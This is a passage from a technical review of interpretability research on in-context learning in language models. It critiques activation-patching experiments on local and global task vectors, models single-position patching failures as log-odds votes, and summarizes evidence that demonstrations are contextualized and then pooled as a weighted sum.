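| Capitals | 86% | 83% | 92% | 80% | 83% | 0% |
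| Languages | 82% | 64% | 79% | 77% | 85% | 0% |
| Professions | 54% | 32% | 53% | 48% | 51% | 0% |
| Religions | 87% | 49% | 71% | 80% | 92% | 0% |

The local advantage depends on which columns one compares. For simple strings, the best local score is 66% and the best global score is 63%, but the local score comes from a single prompt and the global score from an average over many. The local vectors score 17 points higher than the global vector when both use single prompts, and 5 points lower when both use averages.

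Single prompts are the more relevant comparison for how the model works, because a model answering one prompt can't use an average over other prompts. On single prompts, the local vectors do better than the global vector on all five categorisation rows, averaging 62% compared with about 55%. Real demonstrations average 71%. Measured from 50%, the local vectors recover a little over half of the gain from real demonstrations, and the global vector about a fifth.

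Some scores are too close to guessing to mean much. For example, if the researchers drew both numbers in the 2-D task evenly from the ten digits, 55 of the 100 possible pairs would have the answer 1, because ties count as 1. A model that always answered 1 would then score 55%, the same as the single-prompt local vectors with 16 demonstrations. The paper reports little variation over five random seeds and statistically significant gaps between local and global patching, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the differences, but a systematic difference between the two tests still could.

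### Models and tasks that do not fit

The paper tests nine models, with 2.8 to 13 billion parameters, on four categorisation rules. One rule is tested at two prompt lengths, which gives 45 comparisons in total. In the single-prompt comparisons, the local vectors did better in 34 cases and the global vector in 9, with two ties. When both sides used averages, the local vectors did better in 27 cases and the global vector in 18. The local advantage is therefore common, but much less consistent with averages.

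The largest exception is Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA trained further on conversations. On the 2-D task with eight demonstrations, the averaged global vector reached 80%, compared with 57% for both single-prompt local vectors and the demonstrations themselves. On digits, the global vector reached 78% and the better local score was 66%. The global vector may beat the demonstrations because it draws on many prompts, which together contain far more examples than any one prompt. These scores are evidence that a single vector can carry a categorisation rule, though they do not show that Vicuna forms such a vector in an ordinary run.

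The results on knowledge tasks also make the distinction less clear. If the model merges the pieces in these tasks, the global vector should do about as well as the local ones. In LLaMA-7B it did better on capitals (92% against 83%) but worse on religions (71% against 92%). Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that neither kind of vector works consistently across tasks and models, and they describe the division into knowledge and categorisation tasks as a practical contrast, not a complete classification.

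The local vectors also scored higher than the global vector on two tasks with longer answers, both tested on LLaMA 3 8B. They reached 81% against 79% on translating phrases, and 61% against 50% on arithmetic. With 100 test prompts per task, even the 11-point difference could be due to chance. The arithmetic task is also a poor test of learning a rule from examples, since a prompt ending in "11+22 =" already indicates what to do.

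In LLaMA-7B, replacing the local vectors at different positions with their average reduced accuracy to 0% on all five knowledge tasks. Averaging did much less harm in the categorisation tasks, where accuracy stayed at 66% for simple strings and fell only from 65% to 60% for digits. The authors take losses from averaging as evidence that the local vectors hold different information, which an average destroys. The pattern is puzzling because, on their account, the local vectors become increasingly similar in knowledge tasks and stay different in categorisation tasks, so averaging should do more harm in categorisation.

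In the three Pythia models, the position average also gave 0% on every categorisation task. Random answers of 0 or 1 would score about 50%, so the models were most likely producing other words. The later layers may be unable to use the averaged state, which would explain the drop in accuracy even if the positions do not hold different parts of the rule.

### The two patches go into different prompts

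The comparison between local and global vectors has a more serious problem. The global vector goes into a prompt with no demonstrations. The local vectors go into a prompt with eight demonstrations in the categorisation tasks, and although the labels are random, they still show that the answer should be a 0 or a 1. (One table caption in the paper says that patched models receive dummy demonstrations, without separating the two cases, but the description of the method is explicit.)

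For the length rule, the global vector would go into the prompt "dog is". For the model to answer correctly, the vector has to convey both that the answer should be 0 or 1 and which strings get which. The local vectors would go into a prompt like "tree is 1. lanterns is 0. dog is", which already shows the two possible answers, so they only have to supply the rule that connects lengths to labels. The prompt's template words may also help, since the patch overwrites only the answer positions.

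The scoring makes this difference matter more. Zheng and colleagues count any output other than 0 or 1 as wrong, and they report that the model often produced such outputs when the global patch failed. They take this as a sign that the vector doesn't represent the task well enough. But the vector may represent the boundary between short and long strings and still fail to convey which two labels to use. Suppose the model answers 0 or 1 on 80% of queries and is right on 50% of all queries. It is then right on 62.5% of the queries where it gives a valid label, well above guessing. Scoring only which of the two labels the model prefers would remove much of this problem.

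Demonstrations help largely by showing the model the possible answers. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that random labels barely reduced accuracy on various classification and multiple-choice tasks, while the set of possible labels and the overall format mattered a great deal. *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024) also attributes a large share of the improvement from demonstrations to label set and format. In the string task, the model cannot learn the length rule from random labels, but they can still raise its accuracy from near 0% to near 50%. Knowing the possible answers can matter a great deal, as with LLaMA-13B, which scored 0% on both string tasks when given a single demonstration.

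In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) identified separate groups of attention heads for the labels and the rule. The first group favours the possible labels in general, and the second favours the correct label over the other labels. Disabling the top 3% of heads in the first group reduced the share of Llama 3 8B's answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the top 3% in the second group reduced accuracy by about 30 percentage points but the share of valid labels by only about 10. A patch can therefore fail because it does not convey the labels, the rule, or both.

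Todd and colleagues directly measured how much the receiving prompt matters. They took GPT-J's average final-position state, which is close to an averaged global task vector, and added it to two kinds of prompts. Averaged over six tasks, accuracy rose from 39.1% to 79.5% in prompts with shuffled labels, but only from 5.5% to 9.5% in prompts with just a query. Those were mostly knowledge tasks, so the effect may differ in size for string length.

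The difference may not always favour prompts with demonstrations. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extracted function vectors from written instructions and found that they worked well in prompts with only a query but poorly after ten demonstrations with shuffled labels. The random labels in the local patching experiment could similarly interfere with the patched states, since other positions may have picked up information from those labels in earlier layers. The local scores could therefore be either too low or too high.

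The 2024 version had the same mismatch. It tested the global vector in prompts without demonstrations, while the local vectors, which it called rule vectors, can only be inserted into a prompt with answer positions. A fairer test would patch both kinds of vector into the random-label prompt and report how well the model does on that prompt without a patch.

The single-prompt global vector may also carry over the answer to the donor's own query, because the final position may already contain that answer by layers 12 to 15. In a balanced two-way task, that answer would also be right for the new query about half the time, which is close to the vector's 49% score on simple strings. Hendel and colleagues used a dummy query to reduce this problem. Averaging over many prompts should also reduce it. Averaging raised the global score on simple strings to 63%, but it made little difference or lowered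 the score on the other categorisation tasks.

The local patch shows that the answer positions contain enough information to improve on guessing in several categorisation tasks, but not that each position contains part of a rule. If each one stored only a record such as "length 3, label 0", a nearest-neighbour method could use the copied records to beat guessing without representing a cut-off.

### Do the local vectors still contain the string's length?

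Zheng and colleagues argue that the local vectors are more abstract than such records. They collected answer-position states from 1,000 prompts and used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. Along the top two directions, the states grouped clearly by string length. The separation between these groups peaked at layer 2 and then declined, while the groups for the labels 0 and 1 stayed distinct in later layers. This suggests that the model keeps the label and gradually discards the length, although the length could instead have moved into directions outside the top two.

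Next they tried to remove the length and see whether the model still worked. They used demixed PCA, a method from neuroscience for finding the directions associated with one particular factor. It chooses matrices D and F to make this error as small as possible:

‖X_L − F D X‖²

Each column of X is a state at the answer position. X_L replaces each state with the average of all states for strings of the same length. D reduces each state to a few numbers, and F estimates the length average from them. The researchers kept ten numbers, so D picks out ten directions in LLaMA-7B's 4,096-dimensional space. They then removed the part of each state that lies along those directions and let the model continue.

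Removing length information in the early layers greatly reduced accuracy, but removing it from about layer 13 on did little harm. The authors conclude that by then the answer positions hold a "high-level abstraction" of the demonstrations that does not depend on this information.

Another explanation is that the model no longer needs the answer positions by layer 13. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, blocked all attention to the demonstrations from a chosen layer onwards. When LLaMA-7B translated from French to English, blocking from about layer 14 did little damage, because the model had already taken what it needed from the examples. When it translated into French, the layer was about 18. If something similar happens with string length, removing information from the answer positions will do no harm once the model has taken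 what it needs from them, whether or not the states there are abstract. The patching results give this explanation some support, since local vectors worked best in layers 6 to 10, before the layers where removing length became harmless.

The procedure may also have removed information about the labels. In a correct demonstration, strings of one to five characters are labeled 0 and longer strings are labeled 1. The average states for short and long strings therefore differ in label as well as length, and the directions that predict length probably predict the label too. Losing that information could have caused part of the damage in the early layers. If the late states lost much of their label information and accuracy barely changed, that would suggest the model was no longer using those states.

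Some length information may also have survived. Removing the directions that one linear method uses to predict length leaves open the possibility that another method could recover it from what remains. Training a new probe for length on the altered states would show how much was left. The authors say they chose to remove ten directions to isolate length in the early layers while preserving the abstract task information in the later ones, so this choice partly assumes the result it is supposed to test.

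It is also unclear what the abstraction could contain. "cat is 0" helps to locate the cut-off only because "cat" has three letters. Without the length, it shows only that some string got a 0. A late answer position could still be useful if it contained an estimate of the cut-off based on several earlier demonstrations. But the saliency scores for strings gave no sign that information builds up towards the later answer positions, although it appeared to for capitals.

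## Why can changing one position fail when changing all of them works?

Zheng and colleagues copied their local vectors into prompts with random labels, which do not demonstrate any other task. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang copied states into prompts with five correct demonstrations of a different task. Copying the state at one position never switched the task, while copying the states at all the demonstration positions switched it 96% of the time for the best pair of tasks. They conclude that the task is distributed over the demonstrations as a template for the output. However, the same result could arise if every demonstration encoded the whole task and the four unchanged demonstrations outweighed the changed one.

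### The experiment

The eight tasks were to convert a word to uppercase, give its first letter, repeat it, count its letters, double a number, label a word as positive or negative, give an antonym, and continue a pattern such as "A B A B A". They form 56 ordered pairs of a donor task and a different recipient task. Most tests used Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model with 28 layers. For each pair, Cheng and Zhang ran ten donor prompts, averaged the states at each position, and replaced the states in the recipient prompts with those averages. They counted a transfer when the model gave the donor task's answer. For example, with uppercase as the donor and repetition as the recipient, the query "river" should produce "RIVER" instead of "river river".

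"Distributed Representations of Task Rules in Transformers" reports changing three positions one at a time: the last token of the last demonstration, a separator, and the first token of the query. Transfer was 0% in all 28 layers, although a probe at the last demonstration token identified the task perfectly from layer 4 onwards. The probe scored 75% in the earliest layer, compared with 12.5% for guessing, probably because an answer such as "positive" or "34" reveals the task by itself. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the state contains a rule.

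None of the three positions is the final one, where Hendel and colleagues' task vectors usually overrode demonstrations of another task. The models and tasks differed, so the results are compatible. But Cheng and Zhang's data do not support their broader claim that no single position holds the task.

When they replaced all the demonstration tokens at layer 8, the uppercase task transferred to repetition prompts in 96% of 50 trials. The effect depended strongly on depth: it was 15% at layer 4, 30% at layer 12 and 10% at layer 16. Most pairs did not transfer well at any rate. The paper gives an average of 16.7% over all 56 pairs, though the figures in its full table of pairs average about 12%. Only seven pairs reached 50%, all of them among four tasks, with ten trials per pair:

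| Donor task | Uppercase prompt | Repetition prompt | Letter-count prompt | Doubling prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uppercase | – | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| Repetition | 0% | – | 100% | 50% |
| Letter count | 100% | 50% | – | 0% |
| Doubling | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |

The transfer from uppercase to repetition also appeared in three other models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, at rates of 40 to 90%. In each model, the best layer was about 30% of the way through the network. Random activations and noise of the same size produced 0% transfer, so the effect depends on real donor states. Shuffling the donor states among the positions reduced transfer from 95% to 55%.

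### Five demonstrations as five votes

A small model shows how one position can fail even if it carries the whole task. Suppose a prompt contains a demonstrations of task A and b demonstrations of task B. Each adds two units of evidence for its own task, and the model performs task A with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), with L = 2(a − b)

L is the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of A against B. One demonstration of A with no rivals gives L = 2 and p = 88%, so each demonstration is nearly sufficient alone. Now start with five demonstrations of B and replace some of them with demonstrations of A:

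| Demonstrations replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | −10 | −6 | −2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Probability of task A | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 12% | 88% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

The first replacement has almost no effect because four competing demonstrations remain. The same demonstration that gives 88% alone gives 0.2% here. So when patching a single position fails, it doesn't follow that the position holds only part of the task. Cheng and Zhang's accuracy figures suggest considerable redundancy: the model solved 64% of queries with one demonstration, 85% with two and 98% with five.

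The voting model also explains their noise tests. They added strong random noise to one position at a time in an ordinary prompt and measured the drop in accuracy. Noise at any single demonstration position caused no drop. In the voting model, removing one of five agreeing votes reduces L from 10 to 8, and p stays above 99.9%.

The five demonstrations behave here much like the OR gate described earlier. But Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that causes inside neural networks often add up, so each still has some measurable effect. In the voting model, that effect is visible in L but not in accuracy. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend measuring the difference between the model's scores for two answers because accuracy can hide a real contribution that does not cross a threshold.

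Noise at the query position, by contrast, reduced accuracy by 53 to 100%. Cheng and Zhang take this as evidence that the query position is necessary. It must be necessary in some sense, because a model that cannot read "river" cannot convert it to uppercase. But the test does not distinguish losing information about the task from losing information about the input.

Two claims in the paper seem to conflict. The first is that no individual demonstration position is necessary. The second, based on patching different numbers of positions, is that each output position "contributes necessary information". In the voting model, both can be true, because a demonstration can be unnecessary for performing a task and still decide a close contest with another task. The patching test measures how many positions must be changed to override the recipient's task, which may be many more than are needed to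 represent the donor's.

### Do demonstrations really add up like votes?

The best support for the idea that evidence adds in log-odds comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of a persona, such as a narcissist, answering yes-or-no questions. The probability of an answer that fits the persona rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, as in the formula for p. Their fitted model predicted held-out probabilities with a correlation of 0.98. But in that model each example adds less evidence than the one before, so treating the votes as equal is a simplification. The experiment also measured a change of behaviour over many examples, not competition between two word tasks.

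Other models behave less like a majority vote. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) mixed demonstrations of two tasks in one prompt. In a small transformer trained on one task at a time, the probabilities of the two answers roughly matched the proportions of the mixture. They also proved that a transformer could do this by identifying the task of each demonstration and averaging the results. If Llama-3.2-3B worked this way, one donor demonstration among five would give the donor's answer a probability of about 20%. But Cheng and Zhang always took the most probable output, so the 0% transfer they recorded doesn't rule out an effect of this size.

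A single wrong demonstration can also have more influence than it would in an equal vote. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) changed one demonstration so that it followed the wrong rule. Across two tasks and four models, accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58. Some loss remained even with seven correct demonstrations, which should easily outweigh one wrong one if all had equal votes. In one of the tasks, the model had to infer an arithmetic operation from examples. When the wrong demonstration made Llama-3.2-3B change a right answer to a wrong one on this task, 71% of the new answers followed the wrong operation. The damage also depended on the wrong demonstration's position in the prompt.

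This makes the complete failure of single-position patches harder to explain by votes alone. One difference is timing. Jiao and colleagues changed the text itself, so the wrong demonstration could affect every later token from the first layer. A patch at layer 8 comes after later tokens have had several layers to collect information from the original demonstration, so replacing that demonstration's state may leave some of its influence in those tokens.

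### Is there a sharp threshold?

Cheng and Zhang also varied how many of the roughly 19 output positions they replaced, choosing the positions at random and averaging the results over three pairs that transferred well. Replacing 10 positions gave 10% transfer, while replacing all of them gave 90%. They call this a sharp threshold and infer that the encoding has little redundancy.

A simple majority vote does not fit these numbers, because 10 of the 19 positions are already a majority. If k positions are replaced and each position adds evidence w for its own task, the net evidence for the new task is L = w(2k − 19). This is positive at k = 10, so transfer should exceed 50% for any positive w.

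Giving the recipient's task a fixed head start c changes the result:

L = w(2k − 19) − c

If we treat the transfer rate as p, the values w = 0.244 and c = 2.44 match the measurements at 10 and 19 positions. With these values, the head start equals the combined effect of ten positions.

| Output positions replaced | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured transfer | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 10% | 90% |
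| Equal votes, no head start | 2% | 4% | 10% | 23% | 56% | 99% |
| Equal votes, with head start | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 90% |

The fit is not strong evidence for this particular model, since the model has two adjustable numbers and four of the six measurements are close to zero. But it does show that a model without a sharp threshold can fit the data. Cheng and Zhang did not test any number of positions between 10 and 19, where the adjusted model predicts a smooth rise that reaches 50% between 14 and 15 positions. A test with 12, 14 and 16 positions would show whether the rise is gradual.

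The head start could come from tokens that the patch leaves alone. Replacing only output positions leaves the demonstration inputs and the query untouched, and by layer 8 these may already contain information about the recipient's task. The inputs probably contribute little, because replacing them as well raised transfer only slightly. The query is a better candidate. Even when Cheng and Zhang replaced all the demonstration tokens, the model kept performing the recipient's task in 45% of the cases where transfer failed. Its information about that task must have come from somewhere else, such as the query tokens or the kind of query. (A number, for instance, makes some tasks more likely than others.)

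Random replacement may also fail because it leaves demonstrations partly replaced. The 19 positions belong to five demonstrations, or about four positions each. A random choice of 10 positions includes all four positions of a given demonstration only about 5% of the time, so most demonstrations would contain a mixture of donor and recipient states. If the later layers can use a demonstration only when all its tokens indicate the same task, random replacement would work badly until it was nearly complete. Replacing the first or last output token of every demonstration gave 0%, which fits this explanation. The threshold could then result from the length of each output, even if the model doesn't divide the task among the demonstrations.

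Two further tests are hard to explain with any simple account. Donor prompts with one, two or three demonstrations gave 0% transfer into a prompt with five, while donors with five gave 93%. A plain majority rule predicts that three demonstrations would be enough. Three demonstrations cover 11 or 12 of the 19 positions, so the adjusted model predicts 15 to 23% transfer, which is still too high. Cheng and Zhang did not test four demonstrations, so again the jump may be less abrupt than it looks.

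Varying the recipient instead, with the donor kept at five demonstrations, hardly changed transfer, which was 33% with one demonstration in the recipient and 32% with eight. If competition were the main obstacle, a recipient with one demonstration should be much easier to switch. And if transfer required replacing every demonstration, a donor with five should fail on a recipient with eight, unless the procedure reused some donor states. This may be because the average combines pairs that nearly always transfer with pairs that almost never do. In that case, competition would explain why a partial patch fails on the pairs that can transfer, but something else stops the other pairs from transferring.

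### Output templates or rules?

Cheng and Zhang propose that the something else is an output template, such as "one word in capitals" or "two copies of a word", which the demonstrations' states encode. A patch would then work only when the donor's template is compatible with the recipient. They point out that the successful pairs involve tasks with rigid outputs, and that a difference in format as small as a full stop added to the answers can block transfer between tasks with the same meaning. They acknowledge that the model could still infer an abstract rule and use the template only to express it.

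The failure to transfer the full stop is ambiguous evidence about whether the copied states contain the output template. If they did, copying all of them should also transfer the donor's punctuation. But the transfer may have failed because the two prompts were misaligned. A full stop can add a token to each demonstration, so copied states may be placed on tokens with different roles, and the shuffling test showed that misplaced states transfer less well.

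The results of a test with variable-length outputs could come from a patch that had no effect. The donor task was to repeat a word twice, and the recipient task was to repeat it as many times as the prompt asked, as in "cat 3" → "cat cat cat". Transfer was 100% when the number was two and 0% when it was three or four. Cheng and Zhang see this as strong evidence that the number of output tokens must match. But both tasks give "cat cat" when the number is two, so a patch with no effect would also score 100% there and 0% for three and four. The number of output tokens also does not predict transfer elsewhere in the paper, where doubling and letter counting have matching counts but 0% transfer.

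Some entries in the table of pairs also have simpler explanations. Uppercase transferred to doubling prompts in 100% of trials, but the queries there are numbers, and "17" in uppercase is still "17". A patch that made the model repeat the query would get a perfect score. In the reverse direction, doubling has no right answer for a query such as "river", so the 0% result is little evidence of what the states contain. Cheng and Zhang suggest that general templates can replace specific ones but not the reverse, though they say this needs further tests. For this pair, the choice of queries is enough to explain the difference.

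The letter-count task is harder to explain with templates alone. When Cheng and Zhang patched states from this task into uppercase prompts, the task transferred in all ten trials, so the model had to answer 5 for "river". A template for a single digit would not determine which digit to give. The queries had four to eight letters, so choosing a digit in that range at random would succeed about a fifth of the time. This suggests that the copied states conveyed the operation as well as the form of the answer, although ten trials are few.

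The sentiment tests are the paper's main evidence that the model encodes something more abstract than particular answer words. Transfer from prompts with the labels "positive" and "negative" to prompts with "good" and "bad" was 100%, and transfer in the other direction was 95%. When the symbols + and − replaced "good" and "bad", the rates were 55% and 25%. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the model encodes sentiment classification separately from the label words.

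But the donor and recipient tasks sort words in the same way and differ only in their labels, so a successful transfer doesn't show that the patch moved the classification itself. If success means answering in the donor's labels, the patch may have copied only the words "positive" and "negative" into a prompt whose examples already showed the classification. If success means giving the right class in the recipient's own labels, the model would succeed without the patch.

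Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, used a scoring rule that avoids this problem. In one task, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The donor prompt labels the two cases "true" and "false", while the recipient prompt labels them "cat" and "dog". They paired queries so that the donor's answer was "true" and the recipient's was "dog", and counted only "cat" as a success. Copying the donor's label would give "true", and a patch with no effect would leave "dog". In Gemma-7B, success peaked around layers 18 to 20. But their patch copied the final position, after the donor had processed its own query. The result therefore shows that an answer can be transferred from one set of labels to another, which doesn't require transferring the rule that produced it.

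## How are the examples combined into one answer?

Copying states from one prompt to another can show that a position matters, but not how a model combines several demonstrations into one answer. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, studied this in Google's Gemma-2 models by cutting connections between positions, and found two steps. In the lower layers, the state at each demonstration takes in information from earlier demonstrations, which they call contextualization. In the middle and upper layers, the final position collects the results, which they call aggregation. A follow-up from the same group, *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, found that the collected vector is close to a weighted sum with one term per demonstration.

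### Cutting one connection at a time

The main experiments use the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 and five tasks: copying a word, capitalising it, putting a verb in the past tense, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport. A prompt with two demonstrations looks like "Moldova → Chisinau, Georgia → Tbilisi, Germany →", with tabs and line breaks in place of the arrows and commas. Each input, answer and separator counts as one position. These positions form a graph in which a link from A to B means that attention can carry information from A to B.

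An attention head reads two vectors from each earlier position. The key helps determine how much attention that position gets, and the value is the content the head retrieves. To cut the link from A to B, the researchers run the model on a second prompt with the same separators but random words, then have B read A's keys and values from that run in every layer and head. All other positions still read A's original keys and values, so the cut affects only one link, whereas overwriting the state at A would affect every position that reads it.

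They first kept only three kinds of link: from each input to its own answer, from each answer to the final position, and from the query to the final position. In this "parallel circuit", the model encodes each demonstration separately and pools the results at the final position. The table shows accuracy with ten demonstrations, on 100 queries per task.

| Task | Full model | Parallel circuit | With links between examples |
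|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Copying | 100% | 96% | none added |
| Athlete to sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |
| Capitalisation | 99% | 55% | 97% |
| Country to capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |

The parallel circuit keeps at least 85% of the full model's accuracy on the first three tasks, but less than 60% on the other two. For capitalisation, the researchers added links from each answer to all later answers. For past tense, sports and capitals, they added links from each input to the next input and from each answer to the next answer. The resulting circuits keep at least 90% of the full accuracy on every task. The researchers chose the links based on accuracy in this model, which could inflate the figures, but circuits with the same links also kept at least 90% in the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions.

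Larger models still need the extra links for some tasks. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the parallel circuit scores 80% on naming capitals, close to the full model's 89%, but only 34% on capitalisation, where the full model scores 100%.

With only one demonstration, the parallel circuit scores 23% on capitals, against 80% for the full model, so missing links between demonstrations can't explain all of the lost accuracy. Restoring the link from the demonstration's input to the query raises the circuit's score to 46%. The demonstrations evidently also affect how the model encodes the query, perhaps because "Germany" is easier to interpret after a list of countries than after random words. With three demonstrations, hiding the earlier countries from the state at the query lowered accuracy on capitals from 79% to 58%, while hiding them from the states at the answers lowered it to 70%.

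### What each link carries

The researchers next replaced the contents of a link with something only partly wrong. For the links from the answers to the final position, they tried other correct pairs, such as "Panama → Panama City", and pairs that matched a country with the wrong capital, such as "France → London".

Other correct pairs did no harm, so these links do not need to carry the particular words. Mismatched pairs made the model fail on four of the five tasks, which means the links carry the relation between input and answer. The exception was the sports task, where the model kept over 90% of its accuracy even when athletes were paired with the wrong sports. Here it seems enough that the inputs are athletes and the answers are sports. This may partly explain why random labels sometimes do little harm to in-context learning. It does not explain why the capitals task differed, because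 a list of countries followed by capital cities seems to suggest its relation just as strongly.

The links between inputs carry information about the kind of input, such as "country", and the links between answers carry information about the kind of answer and sometimes the task. On capitalisation with three demonstrations, the circuit scored 89%. Its score fell to 81% when the links between answers received input from other capitalised words, and to 56% when they received input from random words. In many of the additional mistakes, the circuit copied the query or another word in the prompt.

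Another test by Bakalova and colleagues bears on whether the model copies from the most similar demonstration, as a nearest-neighbour method would. Attention weights depend on how well each key matches a search vector (usually called the query vector) at the position receiving the information. The researchers replaced either the keys or the search vectors with those from a different prompt for the same task. Accuracy changed by at most 4 percentage points on any task, so the model does not seem to select demonstrations that resemble the query. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) had described such selection in text classification, where some heads retrieve the labels of demonstrations similar to the query. Both findings may hold, since the tasks are different.

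These links also connect this work to function vectors, because most of the top ten function-vector heads for each task carry information from the answers to the final position. Adler and colleagues relate their results in the same model to this division of roles, and their mean-field method separates the two roles without specifying a task.

### When most of the demonstrations are ambiguous

Some English verbs have the same form in the present and the past, so "put → put" could be an example of the past tense or of copying. Bakalova and colleagues wrote past-tense prompts in which seven of the ten demonstrations were ambiguous. The full model still scored 95%. The parallel circuit, which had scored 93% on ordinary past-tense prompts, fell to 56%, and its mistakes were mostly copies of the input. Adding the links between neighbouring inputs and neighbouring answers raised its score to only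 68%. A larger set of links, including some through the separators, raised it to 89.9%.

Information could flow from the clear demonstrations to the ambiguous ones, indicating that the task is the past tense, or from the ambiguous demonstrations to the clear ones, changing the clear ones so that they outweigh the ambiguous ones. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers replaced what the final position receives from one group of answers, using states from prompts in which the demonstrations were all ambiguous or all clear.

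| Answers replaced | Source of the new states | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| Ambiguous ones | All-ambiguous prompt | 90% |
| Ambiguous ones | All-clear prompt | 94% |
| Clear ones | All-ambiguous prompt | 2% |
| Clear ones | All-clear prompt | 46% |

Any information the ambiguous demonstrations take in from the clear ones has little effect on the answer. The 2% result is unsurprising, because that patch removes all the clear evidence. The 46% result is more informative, because accuracy fell by about half even though the new states came from clear demonstrations, taken from prompts with no ambiguous ones. The states of clear demonstrations must therefore change in response to ambiguous ones. Since the patch replaced keys and values together, it does not show whether the clear demonstrations gain stronger content or attract more attention.

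Much larger models are also less accurate when the demonstrations are ambiguous. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026), models with 30 and 235 billion parameters were more accurate with demonstrations that identify the task than with the same number of ambiguous ones. The gap generally grew as the number of demonstrations increased from two to eight.

### The pooled vector as a weighted sum

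*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* examines the pooling step in six Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. It starts from the function vector v of a single prompt. To isolate the contribution of demonstration i, the researchers block the final position from attending to anything except that demonstration and the query. The function-vector heads then give a vector vᵢ. The question is whether these separate vectors add up to the full one:

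v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + ... + wₙvₙ

Each demonstration position has one weight, which is the same for every prompt in a batch. With five demonstrations in Gemma-2 2B, the weighted sum must reproduce the 2,304 entries of the function vector across many prompts using only five weights. The fit was close. The mean cosine similarity between the rebuilt and actual vectors was at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction, and R², the share of the variation that the sum explains, was at least 0.875.

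An attention head's output is always a weighted sum of values, but this doesn't guarantee a good fit. Attention weights change from prompt to prompt, and hiding all but one demonstration redistributes the attention. Either effect could have made the fit poor.

In a stricter comparison, the researchers rebuilt each function vector from another prompt's demonstrations for the same task. The cosine was still often 0.80 to 0.85 and R² often 0.70 to 0.80, so much of the fit comes from what all prompts for a task have in common. The particular demonstrations still matter, since a rise in R² from 0.75 to 0.875, for example, would halve the unexplained variation. Scrambling the directions of the vectors reduced both measures to about zero.

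The team also injected the rebuilt vector into prompts that contained only a query, where it recovered most of the actual function vector's effect. In a smaller test with 20 demonstrations, two tasks and two Gemma models, the fit was weaker in places (R² between 0.69 and 0.90), but the rebuilt vector reached 82% to 112% of the actual vector's accuracy.

If the model pools demonstrations in this way, adding more of them should work somewhat like averaging noisy measurements. Consistent with this, *From Compression to Expression* (2025) found that as the number of demonstrations grew, the task vectors for one task kept a consistent direction and varied less from prompt to prompt.

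### A worked example with three demonstrations

Suppose a prompt contains "make → made", "swim → swam" and "let → let". In this simplified example, each demonstration's vector has only two entries, the first for "past tense" and the second for "copy". The first two demonstrations clearly show the past tense, so each gives (1, 0). By itself, "let → let" looks like copying, so it gives (0, 1).

An attention head gives each demonstration a positive strength based on how well its key matches the search vector. The demonstration's weight is its strength divided by the total. Heads often favour recent demonstrations, so three demonstrations might, for example, have initial strengths of 2, 3 and 6, in order. In this example, contextualization then makes the two clear demonstrations four times as strong.

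| Demonstration | Vector | Strength before | Weight before | Strength after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| make → made | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.18 | 8 | 0.31 |
| swim → swam | (1, 0) | 3 | 0.27 | 12 | 0.46 |
| let → let | (0, 1) | 6 | 0.55 | 6 | 0.23 |

The weighted sum favors copying before the change (0.45, 0.55) and the past tense after it (0.77, 0.23). Only the demonstrations' shares of the attention have changed, not their vectors.

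Changing the content could have the same effect. If the weights stayed at 0.18, 0.27 and 0.55 but the vector for "let → let" became (0.8, 0.2), the sum would be (0.89, 0.11).

For past-tense prompts with five demonstrations, the fitted weights in Gemma-2 2B show a shift much like the one in the table. In the ambiguous prompts, only the second and fourth demonstrations are clear.

| Prompt | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
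|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, links between demonstrations cut | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Ambiguous, links intact | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |
| Ordinary, links intact | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The last demonstration has the largest weight when the links are cut, even though it is ambiguous. When the links are intact, its weight is about zero and the fourth demonstration has the largest. The second demonstration's weight is weaker evidence because it is also high in ordinary prompts, where the second demonstration is no clearer than the others.

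### Does the model change the attention or the content?

Direct measurements of attention agree with the fitted weights. In past-tense prompts with three clear demonstrations out of ten, the clear ones received 61% of the function-vector heads' attention. When the researchers cut the links between demonstrations, that share fell to 32%, close to the 30% that an equal split would give, so nearly all of the preference in this case depended on contextualization. In some shorter prompts, the heads favoured the clear demonstrations even with the links cut. Replacing the keys of the ambiguous demonstrations with keys from clear ones removed that preference, so it comes at least partly from the keys.

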